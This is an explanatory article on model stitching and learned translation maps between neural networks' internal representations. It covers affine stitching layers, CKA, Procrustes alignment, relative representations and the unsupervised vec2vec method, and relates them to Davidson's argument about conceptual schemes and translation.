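# Model stitching and learned translation maps as tests of translatability between neural networks

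## What does it mean to translate between two neural networks?

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining the early layers of one to the late layers of the other with a small adapter, then measuring how well the hybrid does the task that each network did alone. A learned translation map is more general. It is any function, fitted to data, that maps the internal states of one network to those of another. Both ideas come from machine learning, where researchers want to know whether separately trained networks learn the same things. They also bear on whether two speakers could have concepts so different that no translation between them is possible, a question in the philosophy of language.

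### Layers, representations and frozen weights

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes the whole network as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$, where layer 1 acts on the input, layer 2 acts on the result, and so on until layer $L$ gives the answer. Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit, called a neuron. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up along with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's answers are mostly right.

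A layer's representation of an input is the vector, or list of numbers, that the layer produces for it. This vector is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so we can measure how far apart the representations of two photographs are. Cutting a network at any layer divides it into two parts. Maiorca (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, calls them the encoder, which turns the input into a representation, and the decoder, which turns the representation into an answer.

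Some networks are built only to produce representations. An embedding model turns a text or an image into a single vector, called its embedding, which search engines and classifiers then use. The vectors lie in the model's embedding space. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a good model as one that places texts with similar meanings close together in this space.

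Freezing a network means holding its weights fixed while something else trains. Stitching depends on freezing both networks, because if the late layers of the hybrid keep training, they can adapt to almost anything. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) found that such further training can fail to distinguish trained early layers from random ones. With both halves frozen, only the adapter can change, so a good result has to come mostly from what was already in the two networks.

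### Why the coordinates differ

Two networks trained on the same images for the same task will still represent the same photograph with vectors that look unrelated. In Maiorca's example, one network represents a Persian cat as the 512-dimensional vector (0.82, −0.34, 0.91, …), and another represents it as the 2,048-dimensional vector (−0.47, 0.65, −0.23, …).

One source of the mismatch is the order of the neurons. For example, a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) might have two neurons, which produce 3 and 5 for some input. If the next layer multiplies these by the weights 2 and −1, the output is 2·3 − 1·5 = 1. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the representation to (5, 3) and the outgoing weights to (−1, 2), so the output is still −5 + 6 = 1. The output stays the same for every input, so no test of the network's behaviour could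 detect the swap. But if the late half of the original network, with its weights 2 and −1, receives (5, 3), it outputs 7.

The general case takes one line. Let $W$ and $b$ hold the incoming weights and constants of the layer, $A$ the outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replace $W$ by $PW$, $b$ by $Pb$ and $A$ by $AP^{\top}$. Since $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$,

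$$AP^{\top}\sigma(PWx + Pb) = AP^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wx + b) = A\,\sigma(Wx + b).$$

A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and which neuron ends up doing which job depends on the random weights at the start of training. Bansal and colleagues therefore point out that plugging one network straight into another would fail even if the two were identical except for the order of their neurons. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tested this direct connection on image classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starts. They scored the hybrid by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the hybrid gives less probability to the answers the second network would have given. Without any adapter, the penalty averaged 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for a standard one called ResNet-20. Both sorted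 images into ten classes, so a network that ignored the image and spread its probability evenly would have scored about 2.3, much better than either hybrid.

Reordering is only the simplest case, and Csiszárik and colleagues note from earlier work that no reordering is enough to match two independently trained layers. A looser kind of map might be enough. Maiorca trained the same autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate vector) five times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He then plotted each space in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. When he fitted the analysis to each run separately, the digits formed virtually the same arrangement of clusters all five times, but the arrangement broke up when he applied one run's directions to the other four. Maiorca concludes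 that the five networks learned the same structure in five different coordinate systems. That seems right for five runs of one design on an easy dataset, though a two-dimensional plot would miss any finer differences.

Two networks that behave alike may still represent their inputs differently. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that networks with one hidden layer can compute the same function with very different representational geometry. In the two-neuron example, suppose a second input gives (3, 4), at distance 1 from (3, 5). We can add a third neuron that has an outgoing weight of zero and produces 9 for the first input and 0 for the second. The outputs don't change, but the representations are now (3, 5, 9) and (3, 4, 0), about nine units apart. By adding, copying and rescaling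 neurons, Theiss and colleagues built networks that compute the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. They also found networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables. These are small networks on a toy problem, and the paper gives conditions, such as a preference for the smallest weights, under which the function does determine the geometry. Still, equal performance doesn't establish that a given pair of networks has the same structure in different coordinates.

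### Three ways to get a map

In the two-neuron case, the fix is a matrix that swaps the two coordinates back. For real networks, nobody knows the right matrix in advance, so researchers learn it.

Model stitching builds a hybrid network from the early layers of one network, the sender, and the late layers of another, the receiver. Both sets of layers stay frozen while a stitching layer between them learns to convert the sender's representations into ones the receiver can use. The stitching layer is usually an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The test is whether the hybrid network can do its task.

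A researcher can fit a map on matched examples without building a hybrid network. Running the same inputs, such as photographs or sentences, through both networks gives pairs of vectors, and the researcher looks for the function that brings each vector from the first network closest to the matching vector from the second. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ hold the paired vectors from the first and second networks, the linear version is the matrix $M$ that makes $\lVert AM - B\rVert$ as small as possible. The result can serve as a stitching layer, but the fitting doesn't take into account whether the receiving network gets its answers right.

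A map fitted without matched examples has to be learned from much less information. Jha and colleagues gave their method, vec2vec, embeddings from two models, each covering a million short passages, with no passage in common. The method has to find a map from the overall shapes of the two sets of vectors, under the constraint that a vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to its starting point.

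### Two senses of "similar"

A passenger who wants to know which line to take and where to change will get the same answer from a city's underground diagram, with its straight lines and evenly spaced stations, as from a scale map of the same railway. The two are functionally similar for this purpose, but they are not representationally similar, because the distances on one don't match the distances on the other. Two stations that are side by side on the diagram may be miles apart in the city.

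Functional similarity between networks means that one network's representations can replace the other's. Csiszárik and colleagues ask, "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" Stitching tests this. Representational similarity compares the two sets of representations directly, through distances, angles or correlations, and the result depends on which differences researchers have chosen to disregard. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of transformation that researchers have treated as harmless, from reordering the neurons through rotation up to any invertible affine map. A rotation preserves every distance, whereas an affine map can stretch one axis and shrink another, so two representations can count as the same under one convention and different under another.

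The railway example also shows that functional similarity depends on the task and may hold in only one direction. Someone with the scale map can draw the diagram, but someone with only the diagram cannot recover the scale map or tell which stations are within walking distance of each other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove the corresponding points for networks. A stitch from A to B tests only one direction, so their definition of functional similarity also requires a good stitch from B to A. If two representations are functionally similar for a fine-grained task, they remain so for any coarser task derived from it.

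Almudévar and Ortega also conclude that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. This is consistent with the networks of Theiss and colleagues, which have similar geometry but compute different functions, because the two papers use the terms differently. Almudévar and Ortega call representations similar when they contain the same information about the input, so the information a task needs is present in both or in neither. Theiss and colleagues compare tables of similarities between inputs and examine the function each network computes, which can differ even when the networks hold much the same representations.

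### Conceptual schemes

A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts for describing the world. Schemes often differ in mild ways. For example, a language may have one word for a mother's brother and another for a father's brother, but no word like "uncle" that covers both. This difference is easy to explain in English. Some philosophers, linguists and historians have had in mind a much deeper difference, in which one group's beliefs have no counterpart at all in the other's. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi, a Native American language, contains a metaphysics so foreign that Hopi and English cannot "be calibrated".

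The philosopher Donald Davidson set out the link to translation in the course of attacking this idea. The argument in Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, begins from the assumption that having a language goes with having a scheme, so that if two schemes differ, the languages differ too. The converse doesn't hold. Speakers of French and speakers of English may well share a scheme, provided there is a way of translating one language into the other. A scheme then corresponds to a whole set of languages that translate into one another, and two schemes can differ only where translation fails. The appeal of the move is practical. Nobody can lay two systems of concepts next to each other and compare them, but people can try to translate and see how far they get. (Davidson goes on to argue that a complete failure of translation makes no sense. The historian of science Thomas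 Kuhn, one of his targets, described rival scientific theories as incommensurable, which Davidson reads as "not intertranslatable".)

Maps between networks look like a test of conceptual relativism. Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities for trained networks. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network develops its own internals, incompatible with those of the others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks end up roughly alike. A conceptual relativist could adopt the first picture with little change, and an opponent could adopt the second. Unlike a field linguist, the experimenter can record every internal state of both parties, show them the same million inputs, and measure the map's success numerically. Davidson argued that talk of different points of view makes sense only given "a common coordinate system" on which to plot them. For networks, the shared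 inputs seem to provide something like that system.

Calling a learned function between representations a "translation map", however, does not settle whether it translates meaning. Maiorca opens his thesis by comparing networks to languages that express the same concept in different words, which assumes that the networks share concepts. Jha and colleagues speak of translating embeddings and of a "universal language of text encoders". They define a perfect translator more modestly, as a function that sends the vector of each text closer to the second model's vector for that text than to its vector for any other. They check separately that the translated vectors preserve information about the texts. Davidson's interpreter works from sentences that speakers hold true, and none of this involves such sentences.

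If a map works, so that the receiving network can do its task using the sender's representations or each vector lands next to its correct counterpart, does it translate one network into the other in the sense in which a person translates Hopi into English? And if the best available map fails or loses something, is that because one network has a concept that the other lacks, or because the adapter is weak and there is too little data? Davidson treats failure of translation as necessary for a difference in conceptual scheme, but he does not call it sufficient. A failed map would therefore prove little by itself. A successful map would count against a difference in scheme, but only if it deserves to be called a translation.

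## How is one network stitched to another, and what did the first experiments find?

To build a hybrid, a researcher cuts the frozen sender $f$ after some layer $i$ and the frozen receiver $g$ after some layer $j$. The sender's early layers are then $f_{\le i}$, and the receiver's late layers are $g_{>j}$. The stitching layer $T$ takes a vector of the sender's length and returns one of the receiver's length. For an input $x$ the hybrid computes

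$$h(x) = g_{>j}\bigl(T(f_{\le i}(x))\bigr).$$

Suppose the sender produces 512 numbers at its cut and the receiver takes 256. An affine $T$ then has a 512-by-256 matrix and a shift of 256 numbers, for a total of 131,328 adjustable values.

The researcher fits $T$ on training examples and tests the hybrid on held-out examples. Csiszárik and colleagues report relative accuracy, the hybrid's accuracy divided by the receiver's own. Bansal and colleagues report a stitching penalty, the hybrid's error minus the receiver's. If the receiver classifies 95% of the test images correctly and the hybrid 93%, the relative accuracy is about 98% and the penalty is 2 percentage points. If the penalty is zero or less, the receiver's late layers work at least as well with the sender's early layers as with the receiver's own.

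### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

Task loss matching fits $T$ by training the hybrid on the task itself. Given inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it looks for

$$\min_T \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\bigl(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x_k))),\, y_k\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for wrong answers, usually cross-entropy. The training runs a batch of images through the whole hybrid, works backwards through the receiver's frozen layers to find how each number in $T$ affected the penalty, and adjusts $T$ alone. A variant replaces the label $y_k$ with the receiver's own output $g(x_k)$, so that the hybrid learns to imitate the receiver, mistakes included. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both versions and found their results very highly correlated. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model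 Stitching*, found that the two can behave differently and treat them as separate methods.

Direct matching ignores the labels. It asks $T$ to reproduce the vector that the receiver's own early layers compute for the same input:

$$\min_T \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x_k)) - g_{\le j}(x_k)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

For an affine $T$, this is an ordinary least-squares problem, which can be solved directly without gradual training. The matrices $A$ and $B$ hold the paired vectors as before, except that each row of $A$ now ends in an extra 1 to allow for the shift. The best matrix is $M = A^{\dagger}B$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, equal to $(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$ when no column of $A$ is a linear combination of the others. There is also an exact solution if only rotations and reflections are allowed. In that case $A$ has no column of ones, and $M = UV^{\top}$,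 where $USV^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $A^{\top}B$.

Researchers often combine the two methods. Task loss matching can get stuck at a poor solution if it starts from a random $T$, so Csiszárik and colleagues start it from the least-squares solution. They compared 50 random starts with 50 least-squares starts, and only the least-squares starts did consistently well.

### A worked example in two dimensions

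Imagine two networks whose representations have only two numbers each, and four photographs that both have seen.

| Photograph | Sender's vector | Receiver's vector |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | (−1, 7) |
| truck | (2, 1) | (2, 11) |
| dog | (1, 2) | (−5, 10) |
| ship | (3, 2) | (1, 18) |

The receiver's late layers output "vehicle" if a vector's first number is positive and "animal" otherwise. Without a stitching layer, the hybrid would classify all four photographs as vehicles, because all the sender's vectors begin with a positive number.

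An affine map in two dimensions has six unknowns, four in the matrix and two in the shift. Each matched pair gives two equations, so three pairs are enough. From the cat to the truck, the sender's vector moves by (1, 0) and the receiver's by (3, 4). From the cat to the dog, the sender's moves by (0, 1) and the receiver's by (−4, 3). Hence

$$T(x, y) = (3x - 4y + s,\; 4x + 3y + t),$$

and putting in the cat gives $(-1 + s, 7 + t) = (-1, 7)$, so both shifts are zero. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and both have length 5. The map therefore turns the sender's plane by about 53 degrees and enlarges it five times.

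An affine map can fit any three pairs exactly, provided that the sender's three points don't lie on one line, so the perfect fit so far is no evidence that the two spaces match. The ship tests the match because it wasn't used in the fitting. The map sends it to $T(3, 2) = (9 - 8,\, 12 + 6) = (1, 18)$, which is exactly its position in the receiver's space.

Real representations don't match exactly. If the receiver had put the ship at (1, 28), no affine map would fit all four pairs. The map fitted to the first three pairs would miss the ship by 10 units. Least squares would spread the error across all four by changing the second output to $8x + 6y - 9$, which would miss the cat and the truck by 2 units each and the dog and the ship by 1 unit each.

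The example also shows how the two fitting methods can disagree. With the original table, the map $(x, y) \mapsto (3x - 4y,\, 0)$ puts the ship at (1, 0), 18 units from its proper place, so direct matching would reject it. Under task loss matching, it scores as well as the correct map because the receiver's rule ignores the second number. Athanasiadis and colleagues warn that task loss matching can be too forgiving and that direct matching can be too harsh, because direct matching penalises differences that the receiver's later layers may ignore.

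### One map for every position in an image

The early experiments used convolutional networks, which keep the layout of an image for most of their depth. A layer might divide the image into an 8-by-8 grid and give each position 64 numbers, one for each channel, or pattern the layer detects. The full representation then has 4,096 numbers, and an unrestricted affine map between two such representations would need nearly 16.8 million parameters.

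The usual stitching layer for these networks is a 1×1 convolution. It learns a single affine map from 64 channels to 64 channels and applies it separately at each of the 64 positions, so it has only 4,160 parameters. It can recombine channels but can't move information between positions, so it couldn't undo a shuffling of the positions in the sender's grid. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage, because shuffling destroys the image's spatial structure and a good comparison should be sensitive to that. They also tried larger convolutions, which let each position draw on its neighbours, and found little effect on the hybrid's error.

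For direct matching, each position in each image supplies a matched pair, so 100 images on an 8-by-8 grid give 6,400 pairs. When the two grids differ in size, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) first resizes one by interpolation. For transformers, which represent an input as a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), it applies the same affine map to every token.

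### The first hybrids

The stitching layer goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi's *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They noted that a convolutional network trained repeatedly on the same data can end up with different weights, and asked whether such differences are "genuine or just apparent". Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. Alone, it misclassified 43% of the test images. They took the early layers from three other networks of similar design, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of both. They fitted the stitching layer on labelled ImageNet images, using what others later called task loss matching.

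With the identity map in place of a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%. With a trained one, the hybrids made these errors:

| Cut after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional layer | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2nd | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3rd | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4th | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5th | 50% | 52% | 65% |

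Lenc and Vedaldi interpret the table as showing that early layers encode images generically and deep layers are more specific to the task. The right-hand column supports this, since the Places network fell furthest behind in the deep layers, where a network should be more specialised. But even its worst hybrid was right about a third of the time, compared with one time in a thousand for random guessing.

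The same paper includes an early comparison of the two fitting methods. In a separate experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi learned maps inside a single AlexNet that undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps fitted to the representations came closer to the target vectors than maps fitted on the task but led to many more wrong answers, so closeness to the target doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use the result.

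### Networks from different random starts

After their hybrids failed without an adapter, Csiszárik and colleagues added one. They stitched each pair of networks at matching layers. They used the ten-layer network and ResNet-20, both trained on a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, and a larger network called Inception V1, trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

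Task loss matching reached nearly the receiver's full accuracy on ResNet-20 and kept the ten-layer network from collapsing at any layer. The worst stitch, after the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, still had a relative accuracy of 80%, and wider networks stitched better than narrow ones. Direct matching was clearly worse, doing well at many layers but causing the hybrid's accuracy to collapse at several. A further experiment suggests that this is because the directions that vary most in the receiver's representations are not always the ones it relies on. When the researchers restricted $T$ to only 4, 8 or 16 independent directions, task loss matching again beat least squares, which uses those directions to capture as much of the variation as possible.

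Relative accuracy makes the portrait results look better than they are. Stitching one CelebA network to another by task loss matching gave relative accuracies between 99.84% and 100.08%, and a sender trained on ImageNet gave at least 97.02%. But most portraits lack most of the attributes, so a classifier that always gives the more common answer already has a relative accuracy of 87.63%, as noted in the paper. Measured from that baseline, the worst ImageNet hybrid recovered about three quarters of what the receiver had learned, which is still a good result for a sender that had never trained on the attributes.

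Bansal and colleagues independently named and defined the phenomenon in the same year. For two networks $A$ and $B$ of the same design with $L$ layers, let $S_i$ be the hybrid that uses a fitted stitching layer to join the first $i$ layers of $B$ to the remaining layers of $A$, for each $i$ from 0 to $L$. The sequence starts with $S_0 = A$ and ends with $S_L = B$, replacing one layer at a time. The two networks are stitching-connected if every hybrid has a test loss comparable to that of $A$.

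Bansal and colleagues conjecture that nearly any two networks trained by the same ordinary procedure can be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, whatever their random starts and whichever sample of the data each receives. This was not guaranteed, because a large network has an enormous number of weight settings that fit its training images perfectly, and these might have reached their answers in quite different ways, some by memorising. They tested six designs on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet-18 at three widths, a much deeper ResNet-164 and a vision transformer. The stitched networks had at most about 3% additional error compared with the originals, even when the two networks had no training images in common.

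As a control, Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high at late cuts, which shows that the stitching layer wasn't simply learning the task by itself, but it was low at early cuts. A random first layer is nearly as useful to the receiver as a trained one, so a good stitch there is weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing. The same caution probably applies to the top row of Lenc and Vedaldi's table, where all three senders had 43% error.

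### Different training and better senders

The two networks in the random-start experiments differ very little, since they share a design, a task and a kind of data. Bansal and colleagues also varied the training method. In supervised training, a network learns from labelled images. In self-supervised training, it learns from unlabelled images, for instance by learning to give similar representations to two altered copies of one photograph, and only a simple final classifier uses labels. They stitched networks trained by three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) to a supervised network of the same design, ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the task. Stitching added at most about 5% error at any layer. In a smaller version on CIFAR-10, it never added more than 3%, about the same as stitching two supervised networks with different random starts, and it worked in both directions.

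They then trained senders on worse labels. One network learned only to separate animals from objects, and others learned from CIFAR-10 labels of which 10%, 50% or all were random. When stitched into a normal CIFAR-10 network, the first half of each sender's layers worked as well as the original layers, except when all the sender's labels were random. The labels did make a difference in the later half. So a sender's layers can work in the receiver, at least up to the middle of the network, even if the two networks have not learned the same distinctions.

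The remaining experiments tested whether a better network's early layers improve a weaker one. The receiver was trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the senders on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000. With early layers from the 25,000-image network, the hybrid made fewer errors than the receiver alone. Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. Early layers from a network trained for 160 passes through the data improved one trained for 80. The improvement from more data was not guaranteed, because a network trained on more images might have come to depend on more complex features, such as a furry ear, that a network relying on simpler ones could not use.

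The penalty for a sender trained on little data was concentrated in the middle layers, which suggested that the outer layers need fewer examples. To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 images, froze its first three and last three layers, and trained the rest on the full set. The resulting network came within 2 or 3 percentage points of one trained entirely on the full set.

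### Where centered kernel alignment disagrees

Stitching had an established rival. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2019, measures representational similarity without any hybrid. For each network, take a set of inputs and make a table of how similar every input's representation is to every other's. CKA is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the degree to which the two tables agree. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ hold the two networks' vectors for the same inputs, and each column has had its average subtracted, the linear version is

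$$\mathrm{CKA}(A, B) = \frac{\lVert B^{\top}A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating one of the spaces or enlarging it evenly leaves the value unchanged, so the two networks in the worked example have a CKA of exactly 1. Csiszárik and colleagues chose CKA for their comparisons because it had matched up corresponding layers of separately trained networks where older measures failed.

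In several of the experiments above, CKA and stitching led to opposite conclusions. For the self-supervised and supervised networks on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty stayed within 3%. Between networks trained on 5,000 and on 25,000 images, CKA fell as low as 0 at some layers, yet stitching the better network's layers into the weaker one improved it.

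Bansal and colleagues explain such cases with a thought experiment that adds 1,000 columns of random noise to a representation. If the original has 100 uncorrelated columns, all with the same spread as the noise, CKA between the old and new versions drops from 1 to about 0.30. A stitching layer can give the noise a weight of zero, so there is no stitching penalty. CKA is also symmetric, so it can show that two representations differ but not that one is better.

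Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately produced a case where CKA was low but stitching still worked. They stitched a trained network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while keeping the answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of about 0.92 for ordinary stitches between ResNets, and accuracy hardly changed. The reverse is easier to produce, because randomly rotating a network's representations leaves CKA at 1 but makes them unusable by the network's own later layers.

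This doesn't show that stitching is a better measure than CKA. Bansal and colleagues defend stitching partly because its results fit the intuition that successful networks learn similar representations, but they also offer those results as evidence for the intuition. The results can't fully support both claims. In the published conference version, they claim only that stitching can be better suited "in various scenarios", and they concede that its results depend on the chosen task, unlike CKA's. Later theory suggests the two measures are related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a bound on the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment. If this is an upper bound, high alignment limits the error, while low alignment leaves open whether the error is large or small. These experiments roughly fit that pattern.

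### From stitching to shared information

Lenc and Vedaldi defined two representations as equivalent if a simple map turns one into the other, and used this idea to test whether both capture the same visual information. They concluded that the early layers of different networks are "interchangeable, and hence equivalent". Bansal and colleagues went further, saying that two training runs with different final weights yield essentially equivalent internal representations. They took their results as support for the "Anna Karenina" picture, in which all successful networks end up roughly alike. Csiszárik and colleagues more cautiously claimed only functional similarity. On the stronger reading, if one network can perform its task using another's representations, the two networks hold similar information about their inputs.

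Almudévar and Ortega have since shown that task loss matching, which trains the stitching layer with cross-entropy, is equivalent to minimising the information about the correct answer that the receiver's representation supplies and the sender's lacks, counting only what the permitted family of maps can extract. A perfect stitch brings this gap to zero, but it puts no limit on how the two representations differ in matters the labels don't depend on. Papers from 2025 and 2026, including *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) and *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026), argue that networks can stitch well while representing very different information, so a good stitch doesn't show that their representations are similar.

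## Can embedding spaces be mapped onto each other without matched examples?

The stitching layers described so far all learned from examples that linked the two networks, either labelled images or inputs that both networks had processed. Two methods from 2025 can find accurate maps between many text embedding models even when the models have embedded different texts and there is no record of which vectors correspond. Both build on earlier work that did use matched examples, much of it on translation between human languages.

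### Maps from matched pairs

A word embedding gives each word of a language a vector, so that words with similar uses lie close together. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever found that the word vectors of different languages form similar shapes. They took a seed dictionary, a list of words with known translations, and learned a matrix that maps each word's vector close to the vector of its translation. To translate a word outside the dictionary, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and found the nearest word in the other language.

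Later work found that a rotation is often enough. Finding the best rotation or reflection from matched pairs is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966. Its formula, $M = UV^{\top}$, appeared above without a reason. With $A$ and $B$ as before, a rotation $M$ leaves the length of every row of $A$ unchanged, so

$$\lVert AM - B\rVert^2 = \lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^{\top}A^{\top}B).$$

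Only the last term depends on $M$, so the best $M$ maximizes the trace. Writing $A^{\top}B = USV^{\top}$ turns the trace into $\sum_i s_i z_{ii}$, where the $s_i$ are the non-negative diagonal entries of $S$ and $Z = V^{\top}M^{\top}U$. Since $Z$ is also a rotation or reflection, none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which gives $M = UV^{\top}$.

Between two spaces of 768 dimensions, a rotation has 294,528 adjustable values, while an affine map has 590,592. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that if one space is an exact rotation of the other, as many matched pairs as there are dimensions are enough to determine the rotation, provided that the vectors are linearly independent. If the match is only approximate, extra pairs average out the errors.

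### Relative representations

In 2022 Luca Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues avoided fitting a map altogether. They chose a set of inputs as anchors, ran them through both networks, and described every other input by its similarity to each anchor. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares the anchors to landmarks, since we can locate a place on a map by its distance from enough of them. For a network $E$ and anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the relative representation of an input $z$ is

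$$r(z) = \bigl[\mathrm{sim}(E(z), E(a_1)), \dots, \mathrm{sim}(E(z), E(a_k))\bigr].$$

The similarity is usually cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Here is an example with three anchors.

| Photograph | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (3, 4) |
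| dog (anchor) | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| truck (anchor) | (0, 2) | (−4, 3) |
| ship (anchor) | (−3, 4) | (−5, 0) |

In the first network, the cat's similarity to the dog is (1·4 + 0·3)/(1·5) = 0.8. In the second it is (3·0 + 4·5)/(5·5) = 0.8. In both networks, the cat's similarity to the truck is 0 and its similarity to the ship is −0.6. The cat's relative representation is therefore (0.8, 0, −0.6) in either network, although its original vectors look unrelated. One anchor would not be enough to distinguish the cat from other images, because a photograph at (7, 24) in the first network also has a similarity of 0.8 to the dog, but its similarity to the truck is 0.96.

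A classifier trained on the relative representations of one network can work on those of another without a stitching layer. This depends on the angles between vectors being the same in both spaces. They are the same here because each vector's direction in the second space is its direction in the first, rotated by about 53 degrees. If the second network had instead doubled the first coordinate of every vector, the cat's similarity to the dog would have risen from 0.8 to about 0.94.

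In a follow-up, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues used the anchors to estimate the transformation between the two spaces directly, so that one network's encoder can feed another's decoder. Both approaches still need inputs that have passed through both networks.

### What the shape of a cloud gives away

An unmatched set of vectors has a shape, and the shape may be enough. Imagine that one model's vectors form three tight clusters, at 0, 40 and 130 degrees from the horizontal axis, and another model's form three clusters at 53, 93 and 183 degrees. We don't know which clusters contain texts about animals. But the gaps between neighbouring clusters are 40, 90 and 230 degrees in both spaces, and only a turn of 53 degrees lines them all up. (With equal gaps, three different turns would fit.)

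Balestriero and LeCun point out that if a cloud of embeddings is centred on zero and varies equally in every direction, rotating it leaves its averages and covariances unchanged. Those statistics therefore can't identify the correct rotation between two such clouds, so the evidence has to come from finer structure, such as the clusters in the example.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, search for the rotation directly. They scale all vectors to the same length, start from a random rotation, and adjust it until the crowded regions of one cloud land on the crowded regions of the other. They do this 50 times and keep the rotation that fits best, which they can identify without matched pairs. They then stitched together image classifiers of the same design. The stitched classifiers labelled 96.55% of handwritten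 digits correctly, against 96.79% with a rotation fitted on 1,024 matched images. The figures were 72.80% and 73.48% on CIFAR-10, and 31.20% and 34.51% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Both clouds seem to have come from the same 1,024 images, so every vector had an exact counterpart even though the method ignored the pairing. On word embeddings and on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the method often still needed some matched pairs.

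Earlier methods had already mapped word embeddings between languages without a seed dictionary. Dar explains that those methods could exploit the fact that a language has a limited number of words, most words have a counterpart in the other language, and common words tend to be common in both. Passages of text are harder to map because the number of possible passages is unlimited, and two collections may have none in common.

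### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues designed vec2vec around a security problem in which an attacker has stolen a database of embeddings, can't use the model that produced them, and knows only that they encode, say, English text. The attacker also has another embedding model and tools that recover information from its vectors. By translating the stolen vectors into that model's space, the attacker could use the tools on them.

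The translator has an input adapter and an output adapter for each of the two spaces, with a shared backbone between them. To translate from the first space to the second, the input adapter $A_1$ processes a vector from the first model, the backbone $T$ maps the result into a common space, and the output adapter $B_2$ converts it into a vector for the second model. This translation is $F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$, and the translation back is $F_2 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_2$. The adapters and backbone are multilayer nonlinear networks, so the translator can represent nonlinear maps, which an affine stitching layer can't.

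Training combines four penalties, or losses. For the adversarial loss, Jha and colleagues train networks called discriminators to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and train the translator to make them fail. Other discriminators do the same in the common space. This loss makes the translated vectors as a group resemble genuine ones, but it doesn't determine which vector each passage gets. A translator could swap the vectors of passages about cats with those of passages about trucks and still produce a group that looks genuine.

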